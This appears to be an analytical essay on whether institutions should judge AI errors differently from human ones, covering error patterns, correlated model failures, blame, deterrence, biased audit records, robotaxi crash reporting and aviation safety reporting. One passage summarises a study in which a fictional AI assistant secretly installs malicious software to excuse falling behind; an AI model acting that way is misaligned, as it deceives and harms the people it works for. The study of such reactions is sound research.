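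In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are as opaque as AI but thinks human opacity is safer. Human minds are similar to one another and change slowly, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly, and may fail in new ways. Hill would be just as wary of a new kind of human who failed as strangely. This reasoning is a good model for justifying different treatment because it depends on how a source fails, not whether it is human.

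### A wrong dose in an easy letter

Hill's point leads to an argument about evidence:

1. People's mistakes mostly follow difficulty. A doctor who handles complicated letters well will rarely get a simple one wrong, except through a lapse.
2. An AI system's mistakes may not follow difficulty.
3. So a mistake in a simple letter can tell a hospital more about an AI system than about a doctor.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 discharge letters are complicated and 900 are simple. A junior doctor gets 20 doses wrong, 18 in complicated letters and 2 in simple ones. The hospital's AI system also gets 20 wrong, but the hospital doesn't know whether its errors follow the doctor's pattern or occur at the same rate in both kinds of letter, which would put 2 in complicated letters and 18 in simple ones. If the hospital initially considered both patterns equally likely, finding one wrong dose in a simple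 letter would make the second pattern 90% likely. The hospital would learn little from the same mistake by the doctor, because it already knows how doctors err.

The pattern matters if senior staff check only the complicated letters, because they could catch 18 of the doctor's 20 errors but only 2 of the AI's. The argument therefore supports changing the part of the reliability estimate that covers where the hospital expects errors. It doesn't raise the overall error rate, which is 2% under either pattern, or affect how serious the errors are or who is to blame for them.

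People tend to judge AI errors as if AI found the same problems hard as humans do. For *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its results were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants predicting its answers still lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. That was a mistake for this model, though it would be sensible for a human, since failing easy problems is a sign of low ability in people.

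The researchers found the same thing with a parenting chatbot that was usually helpful. They showed parents conversations in which it misunderstood the question. When a person might have made the same mistake, 49% of parents later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. When the mistake was strange, 39% did, although other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, but AI failures are still hard to predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI's uneven ability is a problem because of the kinds of errors it causes as well as their number, and that our intuitions about how AI will perform from one task to the next are badly wrong. A model's successes can also mislead people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements in which people saw a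 model's answer to one question and predicted how it would do on another. After short interactions, people became overconfident about the largest models. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could therefore do worse on the questions people chose to give it.

An average error rate can also mislead. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average looks fine. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

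A hospital can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the letters it sends, because difficult letters then appear as often as they do in daily work. A vendor's test questions may not match daily work in this way. Gans points out that someone who knows where a tool is reliable can use it there and avoid it elsewhere. Anthis and colleagues make a similar point: people trust calculators, which are nothing like people, because they know what calculators can do. As hospitals learn where a tool fails, a single strange error should surprise them less and change their estimates of its reliability less.

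### The same fault in many hospitals

Copies of a model share its faults, while different people's faults vary more. If a program drops a decimal point, every hospital using it may be sending out the same wrong dose, whereas a tired doctor's typing error gives nobody a reason to recheck another doctor's letters. An error found in one place is therefore a reason to look for it wherever the model is used, and a second copy of the model is a poor check on the first.

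*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of ten copies of one model forecasting the answers to yes-or-no questions. It was about 0.68. At that level, ten copies carry as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). The group did no better than a single copy.

Buying models from different companies may prevent fewer shared errors than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.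 More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often.

This argument supports revising the reliability estimate at every hospital that uses the model. It can also justify treating the wrong letters, taken together, as a graver error, since the number of people affected properly counts. But the patient in hospital B is no worse off because somebody in another city received the same dose.

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard, just as two students can miss the same exam question without copying. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the excess agreement shrank sharply and sometimes turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues. But the adjustment can hide a shared fault. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, the method treated whatever those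 models got wrong as hard, so their measured similarity vanished. It reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

A hospital needs to know whether AI models share errors more often than doctors do, but Kim and colleagues compared models with random guessing. Doctors share faults too, for example when they trained with the same outdated dosing table. Zerilli and colleagues make a similar objection to the argument from scale. A supreme court's rulings also reach millions of people, so they argue that wide reach is a reason for high standards whoever makes the decision. A shared fault in software can also be easier to repair, because one update may fix it everywhere, while retraining 500 doctors would take longer.

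Hill's claim that people are uniform and AI systems diverse is compatible with this argument. People share general weaknesses, such as tiredness, but don't all make the same specific mistakes. Copies of one program do, and the next version may make different ones.

### Ignoring a warning

Blame for an accident depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen and prevented it. If two people pass on the same false statement without checking it, the one who knew that the source makes things up is more to blame, because that person could have foreseen the error. This is the strongest of the arguments about blame, but it has no bearing on how serious the error is or how often the tool makes errors.

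A New York appeals court used this kind of reasoning in *LeTennier*, the state's first appellate decision on penalties for misusing generative AI. The lawyer estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. According to excerpts on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges were most troubled that he cited more than half of the fake cases after he knew about the problem.

However, the extra blame comes from the warning, not the AI. A lawyer who files a paralegal's work unchecked, knowing that she invents cases, is as careless as one who ignores a warning about AI. The amount of checking needed after a warning also depends on how often the source is wrong. Under one common American test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden would have been less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

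Suppose 2% of AI drafts contain a wrong dose, one in ten of those injures a patient, and an injury costs $20,000. If reading a draft catches every wrong dose, reading prevents $40 of harm per draft on average. A doctor who could read the draft for $10 worth of time is careless to skip it. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, reading prevents only $4 of harm, and skipping it is no longer careless by this test. Both models might carry the same notice that AI can make mistakes. An institution that blames users more because of a general warning, without considering how reliable the tool was, will become less fair as the tools improve.

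### Errors that look like good work

Readers often treat clumsy writing as a sign that they should check something. AI software writes false statements as smoothly as true ones, so its errors are harder to notice, and the recipient has to find them. If that is right, it is legitimate to judge an AI error as more serious because it takes up other people's time and goes uncaught for longer. The sender also deserves more blame for saving time by leaving that work to others.

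Court cases show why treating AI errors differently can be justified. *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (LawSites, 2025) explains that lawyers used to be fairly safe in assuming that the cases an opponent cited existed, though they still had to check whether those cases supported the point. Now they may have to check both. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (described in ABA Journal), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications. The other side therefore lost money partly because its lawyers failed to catch someone else's errors.

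Fake decisions can harm people other than the lawyer who cites them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes the concern in *LeTennier* that courts and opposing lawyers may spend countless hours separating fact from fiction. Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* adds that the client may lose legitimate arguments and judges' reputations may suffer when a fake decision carries their names.

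But the argument applies less widely than it first appears to. An invented legal case is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a search for its name will usually expose it, while someone has to read a real decision to discover that a lawyer has misrepresented it. The doubled dose that the tired doctor typed in hospital A looks exactly as convincing as the one in hospital B. Institutions can count the time lost to an error and the number of people it reached, and they should give these the same weight for every kind of error.

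### Penalties for errors that mostly escape notice

An institution may also want to punish an error heavily to prevent others. The deterrence argument runs as follows:

1. People deciding how careful to be consider the penalty they can expect, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
2. If institutions catch only some errors, a penalty equal to the harm will be too small on average.
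3. Generative AI makes some errors cheap to produce and hard to catch.
4. So those errors call for penalties larger than the harm they cause.

The usual rule for setting a penalty is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and gives the example of a violation with a 25% chance of punishment, for which the penalty would be four times the harm. If an error does $1,000 of harm and the institution catches one in ten, the penalty should be $10,000. Someone who makes ten such errors then pays $10,000 once on average, which equals the total harm.

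| Chance of catching the error | Penalty for $1,000 of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $2,000 |
| 9 in 10 | $1,111 |

More checking therefore reduces the penalty needed to deter errors. Some courts already encourage checking. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that several have awarded legal fees to lawyers who found AI errors in their opponents' filings. If such awards raised the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, courts could cut the fine by four-fifths and deter just as much.

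The deterrence rule, which divides an error's harm by the chance of catching it, can justify a larger penalty but not a harsher view of the error. An institution can fine someone $10,000 while recording that the error did $1,000 of harm. The rule also applies equally to errors made without AI. Suppose a hospital checks every AI draft but only one typed letter in fifty, and always finds a wrong dose when it looks. For an error that does $1,000 of harm, the rule would set the penalty at $1,000 for the AI draft and $50,000 for the typed letter. Few hospitals would fine a typist $50,000, which suggests that people who use deterrence to justify harsh penalties for AI errors may not be willing to apply it consistently.

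Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm only when the person responsible had a significant chance of escaping liability. They note that this conflicts with the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the conduct was.

Craswell, however, thinks the multiplier is almost never necessary. In practice, people who behave worse are more likely to be punished, so taking more care reduces both the penalty and the chance of paying it. And where people can avoid punishment completely by following a clear rule, the penalty only has to make following the rule cheaper than breaking it. Lawyers, for example, can avoid citing invented cases by looking up every citation. Suppose this takes $200 worth of a lawyer's time, an unchecked brief is certain to contain a fake case, and the court catches one in ten. Any fine above $2,000 then makes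 checking cheaper than not checking, however much harm the fake case would have done.

Rodriguez (2026), a Brooklyn Law School academic and not the Texas judge of the same name, reviewed American decisions and concluded that sanctions have been inconsistent and have failed to deter. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* also thought that reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter. But continuing errors are weak evidence that fines are too small, because the number of lawyers using AI has also grown. Craswell notes that deterrence depends on what people believe about their chance of punishment. A lawyer who is convinced that the software never invents cases expects no fine, so raising the fine will not make that lawyer check, but telling lawyers how often the software is wrong might.

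Heavy multipliers are also hard on the lawyer who is caught, because a tenfold fine makes up for nine others who escaped. Artigliere and Hamilton argue that sanctions should deter misconduct while remaining fair to everyone involved, and a tenfold penalty based on a guess about detection would be hard to defend as fair.

### Who can answer for a mistake

A doctor who gets a dose wrong can explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and lose her licence. Software can produce an explanation and an apology, but it can't pay compensation or be penalised. If an injured patient deserves an answer from somebody who bears the consequences, a person or organisation has to give it.

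An AI can't answer for its mistakes. This supports blaming whoever chose, sold or supervised it, and it may be a good reason to leave some decisions, such as prison sentences, to humans. But it doesn't make the error more serious. If the doctor in hospital A had died before the inquiry, she could not have answered for her mistake either, and nobody would think that made the bleed more serious.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that we threaten people with dismissal or prison partly because their motives can lead them astray, and software has no such motives to correct. That may be true of the software, but the company selling it has a motive to spend less on testing. The reply also leaves out the patient, who may want someone to answer for the injury even if punishment would change nobody's behaviour.

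*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and argues that accountability need not depend on whether an AI can intend anything or suffer. Its example is an AI modelled on a dead person that divides the estate among the relatives and runs a charitable foundation. On this view, the AI's accountability depends on whether it is a good executor. That seems right for deciding whether to let it continue, but a relative who wrongly received nothing also needs someone who can pay. As the mock jurors' reallocations of fault showed, the victim may end up with the blame that the AI cannot bear unless the law assigns it to someone else.

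### Objecting to the use and judging the error

None of these arguments requires the view that using AI is wrong in itself. Someone who believes it is may still want to count that against hospital B's letter. But the 980 letters with the right dose also used AI, so he should condemn its use equally in all 1,000 letters and judge the 20 wrong doses as he would judge anyone's. Deterrence gives no reason to do otherwise. Calandrillo (2012) argues on economic grounds that nothing justifies basing punitive damages on morally reprehensible conduct, and warns against enormous awards imposed simply because someone's behaviour was offensive.

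Moral luck, the term for cases in which we judge people partly by results they didn't control, seems to count against judging the use of AI separately from the errors that result. If two people take the same risk by driving home drunk and only one hits a child, most of us blame that driver more, and the law punishes them more. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose AI-generated letter led to a patient's injury might deserve more blame than one whose letter was correct.

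A clinician who signs an AI draft without reading it might deserve more blame if the patient then has a bleed, but only for failing to check the draft. The risk of a bleed is what makes signing it unread careless, just as the risk of injuring a child is what makes drunk driving wrong. Negligence law requires a similar link between the harm and what made the conduct wrong. That link is missing if the wrong is denying the patient a human author, because the risk of a bleed is not what makes that wrong.

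A harder case is a man who takes his neighbour's car without asking and parks it carefully, only for a stranger to crash into it and drive away. Taking the car was wrong because the owner hadn't agreed, not because it was dangerous. Yet many people would say he owes her for the damage, and that he wouldn't if she had lent it to him. If patients have a right to a letter written by a person, a hospital that ignores this right by using AI might similarly owe them more when a letter contains an error.

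The objector can still make a consistent claim about blame and compensation, but he first has to show that patients have such a right. If they do, the hospital violates it even when a letter is correct, just as the man wrongs his neighbour even if he returns the car undamaged. The right would still not be a reason for an inquiry to grade the bleed as more serious, or to predict more wrong doses in the next 1,000 letters.

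## How uneven scrutiny changes what an institution learns

Hospital B has to rely on its records of earlier letters to predict how many wrong doses the next 1,000 will contain. People who disapprove of AI, or merely distrust it, can change what goes into those records without falsifying anything. They may check AI drafts more often than typed letters, make colleagues reluctant to admit using AI, treat one bad draft as several, or drop the software before it has written enough letters to judge. Even an auditor with no opinion about AI could then calculate the wrong error rate from these records.

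To see how large each effect can be, suppose a hospital sends out 10,000 documents written with AI and 10,000 written without it. Errors occur in 400 of the AI documents (4%) and 500 of the others (5%), so AI is slightly safer, but nobody at the hospital knows this.

### Checking AI work more often

The hospital's auditors check half of the AI documents and a tenth of the unaided ones. If they choose documents at random and miss no errors in them, they will find about 200 errors in the AI documents and 50 in the unaided ones. Their detection rate, the share of actual errors that they find, is 50% for AI documents and 10% for unaided ones. A manager who sees only the error counts may well decide that AI is four times as dangerous. Dividing the errors by the number of documents checked corrects this, giving an error rate of 4% for AI documents (200 in 5,000) and 5% for unaided ones (50 in 1,000).

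The correction works only if someone recorded how many documents the auditors checked. Lists of errors often lack that number, and no one can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database of court cases for much the same reason.

Even if the hospital compares the right numbers, checking only a small sample of unaided work gives it a rough estimate of that work's error rate. With 5,000 checks of AI-assisted work and 1,000 of unaided work, chance would reverse the order of the two error rates about 7% of the time. If the hospital had split the same 6,000 checks evenly, that would happen about 1% of the time.

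Dividing the errors found by the number of documents audited doesn't give a fair comparison if auditors choose AI documents because something about them looks wrong, since the error rate among suspicious documents is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. The comparison also fails if auditors read AI documents more carefully. Suppose the true error rates are 4% for AI documents and 5% for unaided ones, and auditors catch 90% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second. The audited rates will be 3.6% and 3.0%, and the safer method will look worse. A reviewer who expects a machine to make mistakes could easily read AI documents more carefully without noticing, while one who assumes that software gets numbers right would read them less carefully.

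### Hidden AI use

Auditors can sort documents by method only if the writers say how they wrote them. If half of the AI documents come from people who hide their AI use, the hospital records that work as unaided. The effect on what the hospital learns depends on who hides it.

If the careful users hide their AI use, they might make errors in 2% of their documents while the users who disclose make errors in 6%. AI's true error rate is still 4%, but the records will show 300 errors in 5,000 AI documents (6%) and 600 errors in 15,000 supposedly unaided ones (4%). AI will appear to have a higher error rate than unaided work when its true rate is lower. If the careless users hide their AI use instead, the records will show error rates of 2% for AI, half its true rate, and 5.3% for unaided work.

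| Who hides AI use | Recorded error rate with AI | Recorded error rate without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 4% | 5% |
| A random half of users | 4% | 4.7% |
| The more careful half | 6% | 4% |
| The less careful half | 2% | 5.3% |
| A random half, but inquiries expose AI use behind every error | 7.7% | 3.4% |

The last row may be the most realistic. An inquiry into a wrong dose can reveal that the author secretly used AI, but nobody investigates a letter that was right. So the 200 hidden documents with errors move to the AI column, while the 4,800 sound ones stay in the unaided column. If inquiries always work this way, who hides their AI use hardly affects the recorded AI error rate, which is between 7.5% and 7.8% in every case. Courts follow a similar pattern, since judges tend to ask about AI only after they find something wrong.

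Many workers hide their AI use, though survey estimates of how many vary. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that nearly one in ten UK workers have used AI tools against their employer's rules or likely wishes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, puts the share of office workers who secretly use banned tools at two-thirds. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers.

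These figures come from different groups and different questions. Deloitte's one in ten is a share of all workers, including those who never use AI, and it leaves out anyone who quietly uses an approved tool. Some people who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. More importantly, the figures don't include how often hidden users make mistakes, which the hospital would need to know to correct its records. If a third of AI users hid their use and made errors in 2% of their documents, the rest would have to make errors in 5% for AI's true rate to be 4%. The records would then show 5% for AI and about 4.3% for unaided work, so AI would still wrongly appear less accurate.

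It isn't obvious whether careful or careless users are more likely to hide their AI use. Careful users can hide it more easily because they remove the invented names and odd phrases that would reveal it. But they may be more likely to follow disclosure rules.

The disclosure penalty gives all of them a reason to keep quiet, and moral disapproval may cause some of that penalty. Workers also have other reasons to hide AI use. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports from the same Deloitte survey that many fear their managers will think AI can do their jobs, and *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) describes young people trying to keep their jobs. A hospital where everyone admired AI could therefore have the same gap in its records.

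### Counting one error as several

A sensible estimate combines what the hospital believed beforehand with what it has seen since. Suppose staff expected about one error in 20 documents and gave that belief as much weight as evidence from 20 checked documents. They then check 100 AI documents and find 4 errors. The combined estimate is 5 errors in 120 documents, or 4.2%.

Now suppose the hospital counts each AI error three times, perhaps because the error comes up at three meetings, or because one shocking case feels like several. The 4 errors become 12 while the 96 sound documents still count once each, so the estimate is 13 in 128, or 10.2%. Checking more documents doesn't correct the estimate, because the hospital also triple-counts every new error. After 10,000 documents, its estimate would be about 11%.

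A much smaller exaggeration can also change the decision. If the hospital counts each error in unaided work once and each AI error 1.3 times, the 4% method looks worse than the 5% one.

If investigators find a fault that will recur in every similar letter, they can count the affected letters instead of relying on their feeling that the error was bad.

Over-counting can also be a clerical problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, publishes companies' reports of crashes involving automated cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compiled 3,773 of these reports and found that at least 800 repeated a crash already in the files. Some were updated versions of an earlier report, and others came from a second company involved in the same crash. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the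 same 149 crashes. Counting every report as a separate crash would have overstated the total by more than a quarter.

### Dropping a tool after its first error

A hospital might try AI software on 25 documents and drop it at its first mistake. Software with a 4% error rate has a 36% chance of getting all 25 right (0.96^25), so the hospital would drop it 64% of the time. The same rule would reject 72% of people who make errors in 5% of their documents, but few hospitals would dismiss a doctor over a first mistake.

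If 100 hospitals ran this trial, about 64 would drop the tool. Each would have seen one error in a handful of documents, and the error rates in their records would average about 20%, five times the true rate. The other 36 would have seen no errors and might believe the tool was perfect, but they would keep using it, see some errors, and correct their estimates. The 64 that dropped the tool would have no new documents with which to correct their estimates.

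Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They argue that ordinary learning from experience is enough to turn people against new and risky options, though resistance to change is usually blamed on an organisation's character or culture. A hospital could therefore develop a lasting distrust of AI even if nobody there had ever objected to it, so the distrust alone is poor evidence of moral disapproval.

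Slower learning reduces the problem, but it also makes people stick with bad options for longer. The hospital's strict rule reliably catches bad tools, dropping one with a 20% error rate 99.6% of the time. Where one error could kill many people, stopping after the first may be right, because finding out more would be too dangerous. In that case, the hospital should record the tool's error rate as unknown, not high.

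### Distrust that spreads to other AI systems

Early stopping does more damage if one tool's failure discourages the hospital from trying others. Suppose it is willing to try three products in turn, each with a 4% error rate, and applies the 25-document rule to each. It has a 26% chance of dropping all three. If it gives up on AI after the first failure, it has a 64% chance of ending up with none.

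Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants to test whether people generalise in this way. One study used a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made the decision. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get its calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the official. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample and in a sample of people with a background in computing.

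This seems to happen because people think algorithms are all alike. In another study, participants agreed more strongly that algorithms used for similar work in different states are alike (5.60) than that people doing such work are alike (4.46). That belief accounted for most of the difference in their predictions. But participants made their predictions before rating similarity, so they may have chosen ratings that justified them.

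Another study, with 403 people, avoids this problem. Some participants read that different contractors train the states' algorithms and that these have very little in common. Participants who did not read this made predictions that were 0.89 points worse for an algorithm than for a person. Among those who did, the gap was 0.19 points, which could easily be chance. If people simply disliked algorithms, this information should have made little difference. Most of the spread of distrust therefore seems to come from a mistaken factual belief, which information can correct.

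The belief that one AI system's errors predict another's may also be less mistaken than it was. Longoni and colleagues argue that different state agencies' algorithms are unlikely to be similar, because the agencies build their own or hire different contractors. But two AI tools for drafting letters may run on the same underlying model, and even different companies' models share many errors, so some generalising between them is reasonable.

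One of the studies gives some support to the idea that disapproval matters. Longoni and colleagues asked 400 people how far they agreed with five statements about technology, such as that it makes it too easy for governments and companies to spy on people. The more uncomfortable people were with technology, the more they generalised from the algorithm's failure, though the effect was clear only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5. Other statements were about breakdowns and health risks, and none was about whether using the technology was wrong, so the scale mixes moral objection with practical doubt.

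After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants rated the chance of wrong decisions in Ohio lower if an algorithm would only assist a person (4.30) than if it would decide alone (5.39). That lower rating is reassuring for hospitals whose doctors sign AI drafts, but hospital B would not deserve it, because its doctor signed without reading.

People may act on this distrust. In a study of 201 parents and expectant parents, those who read about one algorithm's mistakes said they were less likely to apply for family benefits that a second algorithm would calculate. The study measured intentions, not applications, but when people don't apply, the institution gets no evidence from their cases about whether the second algorithm works.

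*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined deliberate misconduct instead of error. Participants read about a human or AI assistant who either did a normal day's work or secretly installed malicious software on a company computer as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

In the first study, the misconduct worsened people's opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants by similar amounts. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans was practically the same after normal work (4.05) and after misconduct (4.15).

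Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but people still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally, even after reading about an AI that did. Reacting more strongly to the AI is also partly reasonable. Most people have known hundreds of humans and few AI systems, so one case should change their view of AI more. And since the assistant in the study meant to do harm, the result bears more on AI's reputation than on estimates of how often AI gets a dose wrong.

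Newer research also finds that the distrust spreads, but offers a different reason. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human ones, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had a poor experience with one of several algorithms they used became less willing to use the others, even for unrelated tasks. None of this work seems to have measured whether participants thought using AI was wrong, so it can't show how much of the spread comes from moral objection.

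### Fuller records for automated cars

Suspicion can also produce better information. A hospital that checks AI letters more often because it distrusts them will at least know their error rate well. Automated cars are the best test of this argument, because American regulators collect much more detail about their crashes than about those of human drivers.

NHTSA first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. They apply to crashes on public roads in which an automated system was driving at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably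 exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something. Companies must also report alleged crashes, including those they learn of from the news, without waiting to confirm them. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year.

Human drivers don't have to report crashes to the federal government. The usual human baseline comes from police reports, and many minor crashes never reach the police. Comparing all reported crashes of automated cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers therefore means counting a larger share of the automated cars' crashes.

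Researchers can fix this by counting only the automated-car crashes that would have reached the police if a person had been driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, did this for crashes from 2021 to 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports that its researchers judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough to have reached the police. For cars with no human supervisor, they could calculate a crash rate only for the robotaxi company Waymo. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities.

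That makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Without the adjustment, Waymo might have looked worse than human drivers. If 22% was also the right share for Waymo's driverless crashes, its unadjusted rate would have been about 5.9 per million miles, nearly one and a half times the human rate. A regulator who compared the raw numbers would have wrongly concluded that Waymo was more dangerous.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

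The adjustment depends on judgement, so it could favour the cars. According to Jang, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS had classed as not worth reporting. If all of those belonged in the count, and Waymo's share of them was typical, its rate would rise to about 2.0 per million miles, which is still half the human rate.

The other approach is to raise the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. If police hear of 4 crashes per million miles but 40% of crashes go unreported, the real rate is about 6.7. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that corrected for this and for the type of road and vehicle. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower. The researchers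 worked for Waymo, but the IIHS result points the same way.

The same paper describes a comparison based on insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. This method may be slightly unfair to Waymo, because two drivers can settle a scraped door in cash, while someone hit by a robotaxi is more likely to file a claim.

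More reporting also introduces errors. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow an automated car because it can't start driving itself again, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, none of the serious driverless crashes involved reversing.

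Some errors make the automated cars look safer. Among the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which narrowed the gap by about 42%.

Detection also varies between automated systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain. A regulator that ranked companies by their number of reports would penalise those that monitor their cars best. Under the 2025 rules, companies no longer have to report minor damage to a stationary automated car that another vehicle hit, so a fall in reports after June 2025 may not mean that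 the cars became safer.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how easily the two sides of a comparison can count different things. It divided incidents involving automated cars by the miles companies had driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, while human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the automated-car incidents include near-misses and software faults that no human driver would report, and some happened outside California, where miles weren't counted. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

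Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. That may well describe public opinion, but NHTSA did not act on that standard. It uses the reports to find defects, and it says its rules are stricter because these systems do all the driving. The rules do not depend on a belief that automated driving is wrong.

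The reports are also useful because regulators let the cars keep driving. At 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo could expect its first after about 800,000 miles. If regulators had banned its cars after that crash, IIHS would not have had 50 million driverless miles to study.

However, the rules don't require companies to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA declined requests to add mileage, saying that the system is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because mileage figures were available. It also found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but without Zoox's mileage it couldn't tell whether ten was few or many.

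## Penalties and reporting rules that keep the record accurate

NHTSA orders companies to report crashes, and a crash usually leaves a damaged car as evidence. A wrong dose in a draft letter may leave no evidence. If the doctor corrects it, only she knows, and if she signs the letter unread and the patient comes to no harm, perhaps nobody knows. If a hospital punishes every reported error, doctors will soon report fewer, but if it never punishes errors, they may stop reading the drafts. Some institutions have tried to write rules that condemn carelessness without giving people a reason to hide errors.

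### Protecting people who report errors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine them, began inviting reports of safety problems in 1975. It soon arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive them. Under the current terms, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may report a problem, including pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. It stamps the time on the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, then returns the strip without keeping a copy.

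The FAA doesn't ask NASA for the reports and, except for crimes and accidents, can't use them to punish anyone. It may still hear of a pilot's mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
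- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA warns that it passes on reports of accidents and crimes, such as hijacking, with the reporter's name attached.

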